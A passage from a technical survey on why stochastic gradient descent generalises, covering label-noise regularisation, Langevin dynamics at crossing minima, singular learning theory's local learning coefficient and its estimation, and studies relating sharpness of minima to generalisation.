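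Suppose a model has three inputs and is trained on two examples, (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), both with target 1. The weights that fit both exactly are w = (1, t, −t) for any t. On a new input (1, 1, −1), the model predicts 1 + 2t. Without noise, t depends on the starting weights. With label noise, training drifts toward t = 0, because that minimizes Σ|wⱼ| = 1 + 2|t|. The prediction is then 1, which is correct if the true rule uses only the first input and wrong if it uses all three.

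Li and colleagues prove that this preference can greatly reduce the data needed. If only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero, SGD with label noise finds them from almost any starting weights, using a number of random examples proportional to κ ln d. Gradient descent from very large starting weights, in the lazy regime described earlier, needs a number proportional to d. With d = 10,000 and 100 examples, its expected error is at least 99% of the error from always predicting zero.

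Noise of equal strength in every direction does not have this benefit. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar model, with wⱼ = vⱼ², and proves that when there are at most a third as many examples as inputs, such noise fails even if every true coefficient is zero. The flattest minimum is the correct one, but the other minima are only slightly sharper and extend to infinity. Their volume outweighs the difference in flatness, so the weights never settle into a stable distribution.

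Label noise works better because its effect on a weight is proportional to the weight itself. HaoChen and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk that has no gradient. Suppose v starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average of v stays at 1, but one increase and one decrease together multiply v by 0.75. After 100 steps a typical value is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the average is still 1 only because of rare, enormous values.

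Blanc and colleagues saw similar benefits in two other models. They trained a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error went to zero with or without label noise, but test error reached zero only with it. When they fitted a ReLU network to a few points in one dimension, label noise removed unnecessary bends from the fitted curve, shortening it from about 5.2 to 4.3. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports that SGD also ended with a much larger test loss without label noise than with it in deeper matrix models. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves for one class of networks that label noise brings SGD close to the global minimum of the trace on the manifold, not just a local one.

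Tests on image classifiers support the same conclusion. Damian and colleagues started a ResNet-18 from two sets of weights that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but only 76% and 48% of test images. They then trained it further, randomly changing 20% of the labels at each step. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights, and the second came within 1%. The trace fell as accuracy rose, but this does not establish that the lower trace caused the improvement. HaoChen and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Label noise improved the result by about 15%, matching small-batch training, while Gaussian noise of the best size improved it by about 2%.

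### Where sheets of minima cross

The theorem of Li and colleagues does not apply where several sheets of minima cross, because the Morse–Bott condition fails there. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies such places for gradient flow with added noise of equal strength in every direction, known as Langevin dynamics:

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB.

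Here V is the loss, whose minimum value is zero; B is Brownian motion; and a large β corresponds to a small step size. As β grows, the weights stay closer to the minima.

Larsson's main example is V = x₁^(2k₁) · x₂^(2k₂), for positive whole numbers k₁ and k₂. The loss is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. Suppose the weights start on the x₁-axis. The coordinate x₂ fluctuates rapidly around zero, with a probability density proportional to exp(−βV) at the current value of x₁. Its typical size is proportional to |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂), so the valley gets wider toward the origin. Averaged over these fluctuations, βV equals 1/(2k₂), and the slow motion along the axis is approximately

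dx₁ = −(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dt + √2 dB.

The pull toward the origin grows without bound as x₁ approaches zero. The weights reach the origin whatever the value of k₁/k₂, but they can return to the x₁-axis only if this ratio is below 1. On the x₂-axis, the same holds with k₂/k₁ as the ratio.

For V = x₁⁴x₂², the pull toward the origin along the x₁-axis is 2/x₁. Weights that start at x₁ = 1 reach the origin after half a time unit on average. They then stay on the x₂-axis forever, passing through the origin repeatedly, because the pull there is only ½/x₂. The x₂-axis is more degenerate because the loss rises as the fourth power of distance from it, compared with the second power for the x₁-axis. If the two exponents are equal (k₁ = k₂), the weights stop at the origin. This happens in the abx network with target 0, whose loss is ½a²b².

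The argument for this example is heuristic. Larsson's theorem covers any non-negative analytic loss, meaning one that equals its own power series near every point. It divides the minima into strata according to how degenerate they are, as measured by the local learning coefficient and, where that is tied, by a second number called the multiplicity. The theorem concerns the Dirichlet form

∫ ∇f · ∇g e^(−βV) dx,

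which takes two test functions f and g and determines the random process completely. Larsson proves that on each stratum, after rescaling, these forms converge as β grows to the form of a random process that moves along the stratum. The test functions must be zero near all more degenerate strata, and their gradients must be tangent to the stratum. Within the region studied, the limiting process can leave its stratum only by reaching a more degenerate one.

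However, the theorem does not prove that the weights themselves follow this limiting process, or that the processes on different strata join into one. It also does not cover ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic, or noise that varies with direction. Larsson singles out noise whose covariance equals the Hessian as an important open case, and label noise is of this type.

### SGD is not Bayesian sampling

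Langevin dynamics can sample from a Bayesian posterior, which gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the data. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the most degenerate of the equally good minima. SGD would also concentrate there if its noise had the same effect as the noise in Langevin dynamics.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) relies on this connection and states its assumptions. The batches must be small compared with the data set, and the noise covariance must vary slowly across parameter space. The noise must also be nondegenerate, meaning that it acts in every direction. This last condition is the hardest to meet near degenerate minima, where SGD noise can vanish along with the curvature.

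A small model shows how SGD with label noise differs from Langevin dynamics. Let the output be a²bx, with x = 1 and target 0, so that the loss ½a⁴b² has the shape of Larsson's example. The gradient of the output is (2ab, a²). On the axis b = 0, the Hessian's trace is a⁴ and the drift reduces a by about η²σ²a³ per step. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, a falls from 1 to ½ in 60,000 steps and takes another 240,000 to reach ¼. This drift weakens near the origin, where the Langevin pull gets stronger. On the axis a = 0, the gradient of the output is zero, so SGD stops moving, while Langevin dynamics would continue along the axis.

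*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024) tested models with one or two weights. When a line of minima had positive curvature across it, SGD slowed down as it zigzagged along the line, but it reached the most degenerate point, where the posterior also concentrates. When the line had no curvature in any direction, SGD got stuck at less degenerate points, although no barrier separated them from the most degenerate one. In one dimension, SGD with a large enough step size escaped from an ordinary quadratic minimum to a degenerate one. It never moved from a degenerate minimum to a more degenerate one during the experiment, whereas the posterior did as the amount of data grew.

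Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a compromise in which SGD settles locally into a modified posterior that gives more weight to regions it can easily reach. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights spread more slowly than in Brownian motion. They report experimental support from several models and data sets. But their derivation assumes large batches and represents the noise at each point by a single number, which leaves out the dependence on direction that makes SGD stick in the small models.

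### Collapse onto simpler networks

Noise that vanishes on a set of weights can also attract training to that set, even if the loss there is not minimal. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies two of the invariant manifolds described earlier, which SGD also cannot leave. On one, all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, and on the other, two units have identical weights.

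Near such a set, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it, as in the random walk above. Suppose that in one dimension the gradient makes this distance grow at a relative rate μ and the noise has relative strength ζ. The logarithm of the distance then changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2, so the set attracts SGD when ζ² exceeds 2μ. Since μ is positive at a saddle or a maximum, enough noise can make SGD converge to either.

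Label noise can make training converge to a strict saddle, as in the abx network with target 1. Near the saddle at the origin, each step multiplies (a + b)/√2, the coordinate along the escape direction, by 1 + η(1 + ε). With η = 0.1 and label noise ε = ±4, the factor is 1.5 or 0.7. The product of these factors is 1.05, so the coordinate usually grows and training escapes. With ε = ±5, the factors are 1.6 and 0.6 and their product is 0.96, so weights that start close to the saddle usually converge to it. The theorem that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle doesn't rule this out, because it assumes exact gradients. In this example, the noise has to be several times larger than the target.

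Less noise is needed to keep a network from learning weak patterns in the data than strong ones. Chen and colleagues find that in a linear network with one hidden layer, noise prevents the network from learning any mode whose singular value is below ηζ²/2, where ζ is now the size of the gradient noise. Their analysis assumes that both the noise and the starting weights line up with the modes. For the earlier example with singular values 2 and 1, ηζ² = 3 gives a threshold of 1.5, so the network learns only the strong mode. In 10 time units, the weak mode typically shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the step size is then cut to a tenth, the weak mode can grow again but needs about 6 time units to return to its earlier size. This delay has the same benefits and risks as early stopping.

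Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. After training, many layers contained large groups of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Each group looks like a single unit split equally, a pattern that Zhang, Saxe and Latham did not see in their saddle-to-saddle experiments. Larger step sizes generally left fewer distinct units, as the theory predicts, but batch size had no such simple effect.

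They also tested why it helps to keep training with a large step size after the training loss and test accuracy have stopped improving. At a step size of 0.1, both levelled off after about 10,000 steps. The longer the researchers then waited before reducing the step size to 0.01, the fewer distinct units remained and the higher the final test accuracy was. This fits the idea that collapse prevents overfitting, although longer training may also have improved the networks in other ways.

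## The learning coefficient as a measure of degeneracy

In both Larsson's theorem and Bayesian inference, the weights end up at the more degenerate of several equally good minima, so we need a way to compare how degenerate minima are. The simplest measure, a count of the Hessian's zero eigenvalues, misses large differences. At the origin, x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴ both have a zero Hessian, but the first has its only minimum there, while the second is minimal along both axes. The count is also the same for x² + y⁴, where y slightly affects the loss, and for x², where y has no effect.

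Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures volume instead. A statistical model is singular if different weights can give the same predictions, or if some small change to the weights leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. Redundant weights make neural networks singular. The theory describes how singular models learn by Bayesian inference.

### Volume near a minimum

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start with a minimum and a small ball around it that contains no weights with a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. For an analytic loss,

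V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero, where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the positive whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, therefore interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half the remaining error.

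For x², the loss is below ε when |x| < √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = ½ and m = 1. For x⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. If a loss depends on d weights and has positive curvature in every direction, the low-loss region is approximately an ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Such models are called regular, and for them 2λ is the number of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting networks, treats λ as a measure of a network's effective complexity.

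The function x²y² shows where the multiplicity comes from. In the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when |xy| < √ε. The area of this region is

4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)),

so λ = ½ and m = 2. For ε = 10⁻⁶ the area is 0.032, about eight times the area for x² in the same square, although λ is the same.

| Loss in the plane | Zero Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
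| x² + y² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | ¾ | 1 |
| x² | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 2 | ½ | 1 |
| x²y² | 2 | ½ | 2 |
| x²y⁴ | 2 | ¼ | 1 |

For a product of even powers xⱼ^(2kⱼ), λ is the smallest value of 1/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. By resolution of singularities, a theorem in algebraic geometry, a change of coordinates can turn any analytic loss into such a product locally. The change also multiplies the volume element by powers |uⱼ|^(hⱼ), and λ becomes the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all the coordinate patches. λ is therefore always rational, since hⱼ and kⱼ are integers. For example, substituting x = u and y = uv turns x² + y² into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the area element by |u|, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table.

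### What λ ignores

Curvature affects the constant c but not λ. In the abx network with target 1, λ is ½ at every point on the hyperbola ab = 1, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), where the nonzero curvatures are 2 and 100.01. So when label noise moves the weights along this hyperbola toward a lower Hessian trace, λ doesn't change. More generally, Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ the same, though it can change the trace.

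The data also affect λ and m. With target 0, the minima for the model abx form two crossing lines. λ is still ½ everywhere on them, but m is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere. For abcx with the same target, m is 3 at the origin. The model a²bx from the previous section, also with target 0, has λ = ½ on the axis b = 0 except at the origin, and λ = ¼ on the axis a = 0.

The theory defines λ using the population loss, which is the average loss over the data distribution, rather than the training loss. This choice matters for overparameterised networks because, with one output and d training examples, the training loss has λ = d/2 at all of Cooper's perfect fits, so its λ cannot be used to tell which fits generalise.

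### The free-energy formula

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution φ(w) over the weights. After n examples, it gives each setting of the weights a probability density proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)). Here Lₙ is the training loss, measured as the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the correct outputs. To find the total probability of a region around a minimum w*, we integrate this density over the region. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the integral without the overall normalisation, so a lower F means a higher probability. Watanabe's formula, which Lau and colleagues adapt to a local region, is

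F = nLₙ(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded random term.

The middle terms come from the volume. An excess loss of ε multiplies the density by e^(−nε), so most of the integral comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times V(1/n), and −ln V(1/n) is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a constant.

A second result concerns new data. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* restates it, the expected generalisation error of Bayesian inference is

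λ/n

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. This error is the average extra log-loss of the posterior's combined predictions, compared with knowing the true distribution. Here λ is the smallest value at any of the best weights. With 100,000 examples, a regular model with 1,000 weights has an expected error of about 0.005. A singular model with λ = 50 has an expected error of about 0.0005, however many weights it has.

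Both results assume independent examples, an analytic loss, a bounded set of weights and a prior that is positive at the best weights. They also require that all the best weights make the same predictions, and that the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any others has a mean of at least some fixed multiple of its mean square. The last two conditions hold if the network can represent the true distribution exactly, as the λ/n result requires. Lau and colleagues note that it is unclear how reasonable these conditions are for real data. The formulas also describe the limit as n grows while the network stays fixed, and a network with more weights than examples may be far from that limit.

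### When more data changes the preferred solution

The formula implies that the preferred solution can change as the data set grows. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.01 higher than solution B's, but its λ is 5 lower. Relative to B, the higher loss adds 0.01n to A's free energy, and the lower λ subtracts 5 ln n. The two effects balance at n ≈ 4,170, so A is preferred below that size and B above it.

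| Examples n | Cost of A's higher loss, 0.01n | Benefit of A's lower λ, 5 ln n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,500 | 45 | 42.1 | 19 to 1 for B |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | 3 × 10²³ to 1 for B |

The posterior therefore moves from A to B within a few hundred examples. The table leaves out the bounded terms and the multiplicities, so the exact position of the switch is uncertain. A difference of 3 in the omitted terms would move the switch by about 340 examples.

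If the two losses are equal, no switch occurs, and the odds in favour of A are about n⁵ to 1. Wang and Murfet call this preference internal model selection. They point out that applying it to SGD-trained networks assumes that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. The small models in the previous section show that it does not always do so.

### Estimating λ near a trained network

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of network, so researchers usually estimate it by sampling. Suppose we draw weights near a minimum with probability proportional to exp(−t × excess loss), for some large t. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the excess loss ε has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·e^(−tε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, so multiplying the average excess loss by t gives λ. If the loss is x², for example, x has variance 1/(2t), so the average excess loss is 1/(2t) and the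 estimate is ½.

The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses t = n/ln n and the training loss. It draws samples with a version of Langevin dynamics that computes the gradient on small batches, and adds a penalty (γ/2)|w − w*|² to keep the samples near the trained weights w*. Each sample takes about as much computation as one training step.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi had derived exact values of λ in 2024. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Larger step sizes, smaller batches and stronger momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. The exact values of λ for these networks are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them. The training settings could also have improved test accuracy through something other than λ.

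The penalty γ is one source of error. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that choosing γ involves a compromise, because the samples must cover the volume around the minimum without including other minima nearby. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* found that changing γ and the sampler's step size altered the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude, so researchers can compare estimates only if they keep these settings fixed. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the estimator with the penalty converges to λ.

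A multiplicity above 1 adds a bias of about −(m − 1)/ln t, which shrinks very slowly as t grows. For x²y² with t = 10,000, the estimate is about 0.39 instead of 0.5.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids some of these difficulties by estimating the local volume directly, with only a few samples and without the penalty. It measures how much the network's predictions change instead of how much the loss rises, so it also applies to networks that are not near a minimum.

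### Noise in the estimates

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, studies another source of error, the noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. The estimator above needs the loss at the minimum as a baseline. An alternative multiplies the variance of the sampled loss by t², which gives λ because the gamma distribution has variance λ/t². A constant shift in the loss does not affect this estimator, but batch noise adds to the variance.

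Cai tested both approaches on u² and u²v², for which λ is ½, with t = 10,000. Each loss was the average of 64 evaluations, each with noise of standard deviation 0.002. This noise adds 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the variance estimate. Without a correction for it, the estimates were 6.8 and 6.7. The first estimator gave about 11 for both functions when Cai used the lowest noisy loss as the baseline, because an error of 0.001 in the baseline changes the result by 10.

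The correction evaluates each sampled setting of the weights on several batches, estimates the noise from the differences between the results, and subtracts the noise's contribution. It gave 0.58 for u² and 0.43 for u²v². The remaining differences from ½ come partly from the sampler's finite step size and, for u²v², from the multiplicity.

The noise can also hide trends during training. In five networks trained on MNIST, it made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the data). Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in every network, but the corrected one rose.

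Another problem is that a network is rarely at a minimum during training. Although λ is always positive, the estimator that uses the current loss as its baseline averaged −3,161 at epoch 1 and stayed negative until epoch 8, because the samples had moved to lower losses. Even a linear loss, which has no curvature and no minimum, gives a negative value for this estimator and a positive one for the variance version. The size of both values depends on how far the samples can move from the starting point. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a measure of how much the loss fluctuates nearby, which equals λ only under stronger conditions.

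### Developmental stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used estimates of λ to divide training into stages. They trained a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights, and a transformer with about 50,000 weights on a regression task. Each prompt in the regression task contains examples from a new linear function, and the model must predict the next output. They estimated λ at many points during training, smoothed the curve, and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in what each model computed.

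| Model | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language | 900–6,500 | learns common short sequences and uses token positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | attention heads begin to track the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | heads find earlier uses of a token and predict what followed |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | predicts the average answer, ignoring the prompt |
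| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples in the prompt |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | becomes less accurate on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | continues to lose accuracy on such inputs |

Each model also had a fifth stage, in which they found no major change. The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared with each of five random seeds. The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian showed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model. These statistics mostly reflect the sharpest directions, so they could miss changes in the many flat ones. The test loss clearly showed two of the boundaries in the regression model, but it was a weaker guide for the language model.

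The estimated λ fell during the third stage of the language model's training and during the third and fourth stages of the regression model's. In those regression stages, many weights in a normalisation layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to other weights and may explain part of the fall. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics do not explain these decreases, because a network following them learns increasingly complex functions. The regression model also got worse on unusual inputs during a fall in λ, even as it improved on typical ones.

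λ is correlated with these changes, but Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. They applied the estimator far from any minimum, where it can measure slope as well as degeneracy. For the language model they used t = 100/ln 100, or about 22, so they sampled at a much coarser scale than the limit that defines λ. The stage boundaries also depend on how much they smoothed the curve and how level they required it to be. The agreement across seeds makes it likely that the estimates reflect something real in training, but it is less certain that they measure the learning coefficient.

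### Grokking as a choice between basins

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new data until much later, when its accuracy on that data rises abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes that the network moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower λ. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy. This holds throughout training because the number of examples does not change, so the free-energy formula cannot explain the delay, which depends on how SGD moves between the solutions.

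The main experiment trained networks with 1,024 hidden units and a quadratic activation to add two numbers modulo 53. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new data rose sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed during the fall, and the estimates used only training data. The Hessian's trace followed a similar curve until the end of this transition, then started to rise while λ kept falling.

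The exact formulas in the paper do not predict this fall. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, the memorising solution has λ of at most ½pK, and the later solution has

λ = ½K(3p − 1).

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give λ values of 27,136 and 80,896, with the higher value for the generalising solution. The comparison is unfair because the first formula holds the input weights fixed and counts only the output weights. The second formula also assumes a generic solution that uses every hidden unit, and its value is only 512 below that of a regular model with the same number of weights. A trained network that uses fewer distinct units would have a lower λ. The evidence for a fall in λ therefore comes from the estimates, which have the errors described above.

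Wang and Murfet tested the preference for a lower λ more directly, by changing the training data. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. They calculated how each example affects the λ of each solution, then gave more or less weight to the examples that would raise one λ relative to the other. Retraining on the reweighted data changed the share of networks that learned each rule, as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the reweighting could also have favoured one rule for reasons unrelated to λ.

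### Bounds that do not require Bayesian inference

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, connect λ to two measures of complexity that apply to any training method. The first is the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. They prove that at any local minimum of an analytic population loss,

rank of the Hessian ≤ 2λ.

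The proof changes coordinates so that the excess loss becomes |u|² + R(v). Here u has r coordinates, one for each nonzero Hessian eigenvalue, and the remainder R is never negative and has no quadratic part. The volume where |u|² < ε shrinks as ε^(r/2), and adding R can only reduce the low-loss volume, so λ is at least r/2. R also has no cubic term, which would make it negative on one side, so it grows no faster than the fourth power of distance. With d weights, λ is therefore at most r/2 + (d − r)/4. The number of zero eigenvalues sets these bounds, and the higher-order terms determine where λ falls between them.

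One of their examples is a linear network with 26 weights, connecting three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs. The true function has rank one, and they compare three settings of the weights that compute it exactly.

| Perfect fit | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| both hidden units have output weights, but only one has input weights | 14 | 14 |
| both hidden units have input weights, but only one has output weights | 21 | 21 |
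| one hidden unit has all its weights at zero | 12 | 14 |

The learning coefficient therefore depends on the weights as well as the function. The third setting is degenerate in more directions than the first, but it has the same λ because some of those directions still affect the loss at fourth order.

The second measure is a covering number. Consider every network whose weights lie within a distance δ of a perfect solution, and record its loss on each possible example. The covering number is the smallest number of these loss functions needed for every other one to lie within τ of one of them. Muta and Imaizumi prove that it is at most

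(1 + 2K/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ)

for every τ > Cδ², where K and C are constants. The exponent is 2λ instead of the number of weights, as in classical bounds. From this they derive a bound on the error of any network within that distance:

population loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λKB/n) + Cδ² + η,

with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)), where B is the largest possible loss on one example. It does not matter how training found the weights, so the bound covers SGD as well as Bayesian inference.

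This more general guarantee is much weaker. With λ = 50, K = B = 1 and a million examples, the square-root term is 0.96, almost as large as the maximum possible loss. The Bayesian formula gives an expected error of 0.00005 for the same λ and n. More data does not shrink the term Cδ² unless training also ends closer to a perfect solution.

The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the best possible predictor exactly, and that training ends near weights that do so. The second assumption excludes memorising solutions, which fit the training data but are far from any weights that predict well on new data. Much of explaining generalisation is explaining why training ends near one kind of solution and not the other.

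The proof first derives the covering bound with the Hessian rank as the exponent, then replaces the rank with the larger number 2λ, so it does not show that λ predicts generalisation better than the Hessian does. The replacement raises the exponent from 12 to 14 for the third perfect fit in the table. The advantage of λ is practical, since measured eigenvalues often decline gradually towards zero, and an estimate of 2λ suggests how many to count. In networks with the smooth GELU activation, the estimated 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. The results for ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic, did not clearly support the bound.

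## Whether flatter minima generalise better

The flat-minima hypothesis is older than the learning coefficient. Its premises are that training tends to end where the loss stays low over a wide region of weights, that networks in such regions compute simpler or more robust functions, and that such functions predict new data well.

There are two reasons to believe the first premise. The gradient noise produced by label noise moves the weights towards lower curvature, as described earlier, and training is more likely to reach a wide region than a narrow one.

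The second premise, that flatter minima generalise better, goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), who described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights where the error stays nearly constant. If rounding the weights hardly changes the loss, storing the network takes fewer digits. A weight that can move by 0.1 instead of 0.001 needs about 6.6 fewer bits, or about 6,600 fewer for a thousand such weights. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) describe a second argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. Changing a classifier's weights shifts the boundaries between its classes, so if the training examples keep their classes anyway, the boundaries must lie some distance from them.

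A counting argument supports the third premise. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ functions with descriptions of at most 100 bits. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 1,000 random examples with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. The chance that any function with such a short description is wrong this often and still fits all the examples is therefore below 10⁻¹⁵.

The second premise is the weak point. The number of bits needed to store the weights is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of the function the network computes. A network at a sharp minimum may compute a simple function that has a short description in some other form.

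The hypothesis that flatter minima generalise better became popular after Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that training with large batches leads to sharper minima and worse generalisation. Johannsen (2026) repeated the comparison on a small scale in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was 11.8 times higher with large batches than with small ones, with a gap of 1.61 percentage points in generalisation. Neither result establishes that flatness causes better generalisation, because batch size could affect curvature and accuracy separately.

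### Rescaling changes flatness but not the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the usual measures of flatness depend on how the weights are scaled. In the abx network, all the minima on ab = 1 compute the same function, but the nonzero curvature at (a, 1/a) is a² + 1/a², which grows without limit as a does.

Other definitions of flatness have the same problem. Keskar and colleagues used the largest rise in loss within a small distance of the minimum. The point (100, 0) is 0.01 away from the minimum at (100, 0.01), and its output is zero and its loss is ½. Within the same distance of (1, 1), the largest rise is only about 0.0001.

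Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition fails differently, because it makes every minimum equally flat. The weights for which ab is within s of 1 form a strip around the hyperbola, and the strip's height at a is 2s/a. Its area between a = 1 and a = 2 is 2s·ln 2. Each further doubling of a adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network also has infinite volume, provided that neither layer's weights are all zero.

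In deep ReLU networks, rescaling can sharpen many directions at once. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, some rescaling makes at least r − m eigenvalues arbitrarily large. More general changes of coordinates can make one minimum flatter and another sharper at the same time. The local learning coefficient stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, so Muta and Imaizumi suggest it as a new notion of flatness.

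The objection proves that a network can generalise well at a very sharp minimum, but flatness may still predict generalisation among the minima that training reaches. Gradient descent cannot converge to minima that are too sharp for its step size.

### Measures that allow for scale

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its own size. Kwon and colleagues introduced this measure, called adaptive sharpness, in 2021. To calculate it for small changes, we multiply each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of the two weights it refers to. At every point on the hyperbola ab = 1, all entries of the result are 1, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 2. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is an earlier proposal with a similar aim.

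Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a large number brings both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness close to zero without changing any prediction. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, therefore also tested a version of the measure that first divides the outputs by their spread.

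### What the correlation studies found

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of complexity measures, testing 40 of them on more than 10,000 trained image classifiers. Measures based on sharpness predicted generalisation relatively well, while many based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with it.

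They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, −1 if it puts every pair in the wrong order, and 0 if it does no better than chance. As *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) explains, they calculated it while varying one training setting at a time, so that a measure could not score well by tracking just one setting. Two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights scored 0.360 and 0.398, which means they ordered about 68% and 70% of pairs correctly. Dziugaite and colleagues later objected that averaging over many comparisons can hide cases where a measure fails.

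Andriushchenko and colleagues found many such cases in newer networks, even with adaptive sharpness.

| Networks | What varied | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | regularisation, data augmentation, learning rate | near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate and other settings | no useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on shifted test images |
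| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on the same text | random seed only | at most 0.04 |

A negative correlation means that the flatter networks made more errors. The BERT models' error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one test outside their training distribution, but sharpness did not distinguish the better models from the worse ones.

They also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error. When they pooled all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

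The learning rate explains some of these reversals. Larger learning rates led to lower sharpness in both kinds of network. Larger rates often improve generalisation when a network starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features the network has already learned. A larger learning rate can therefore lower sharpness whether or not it improves generalisation.

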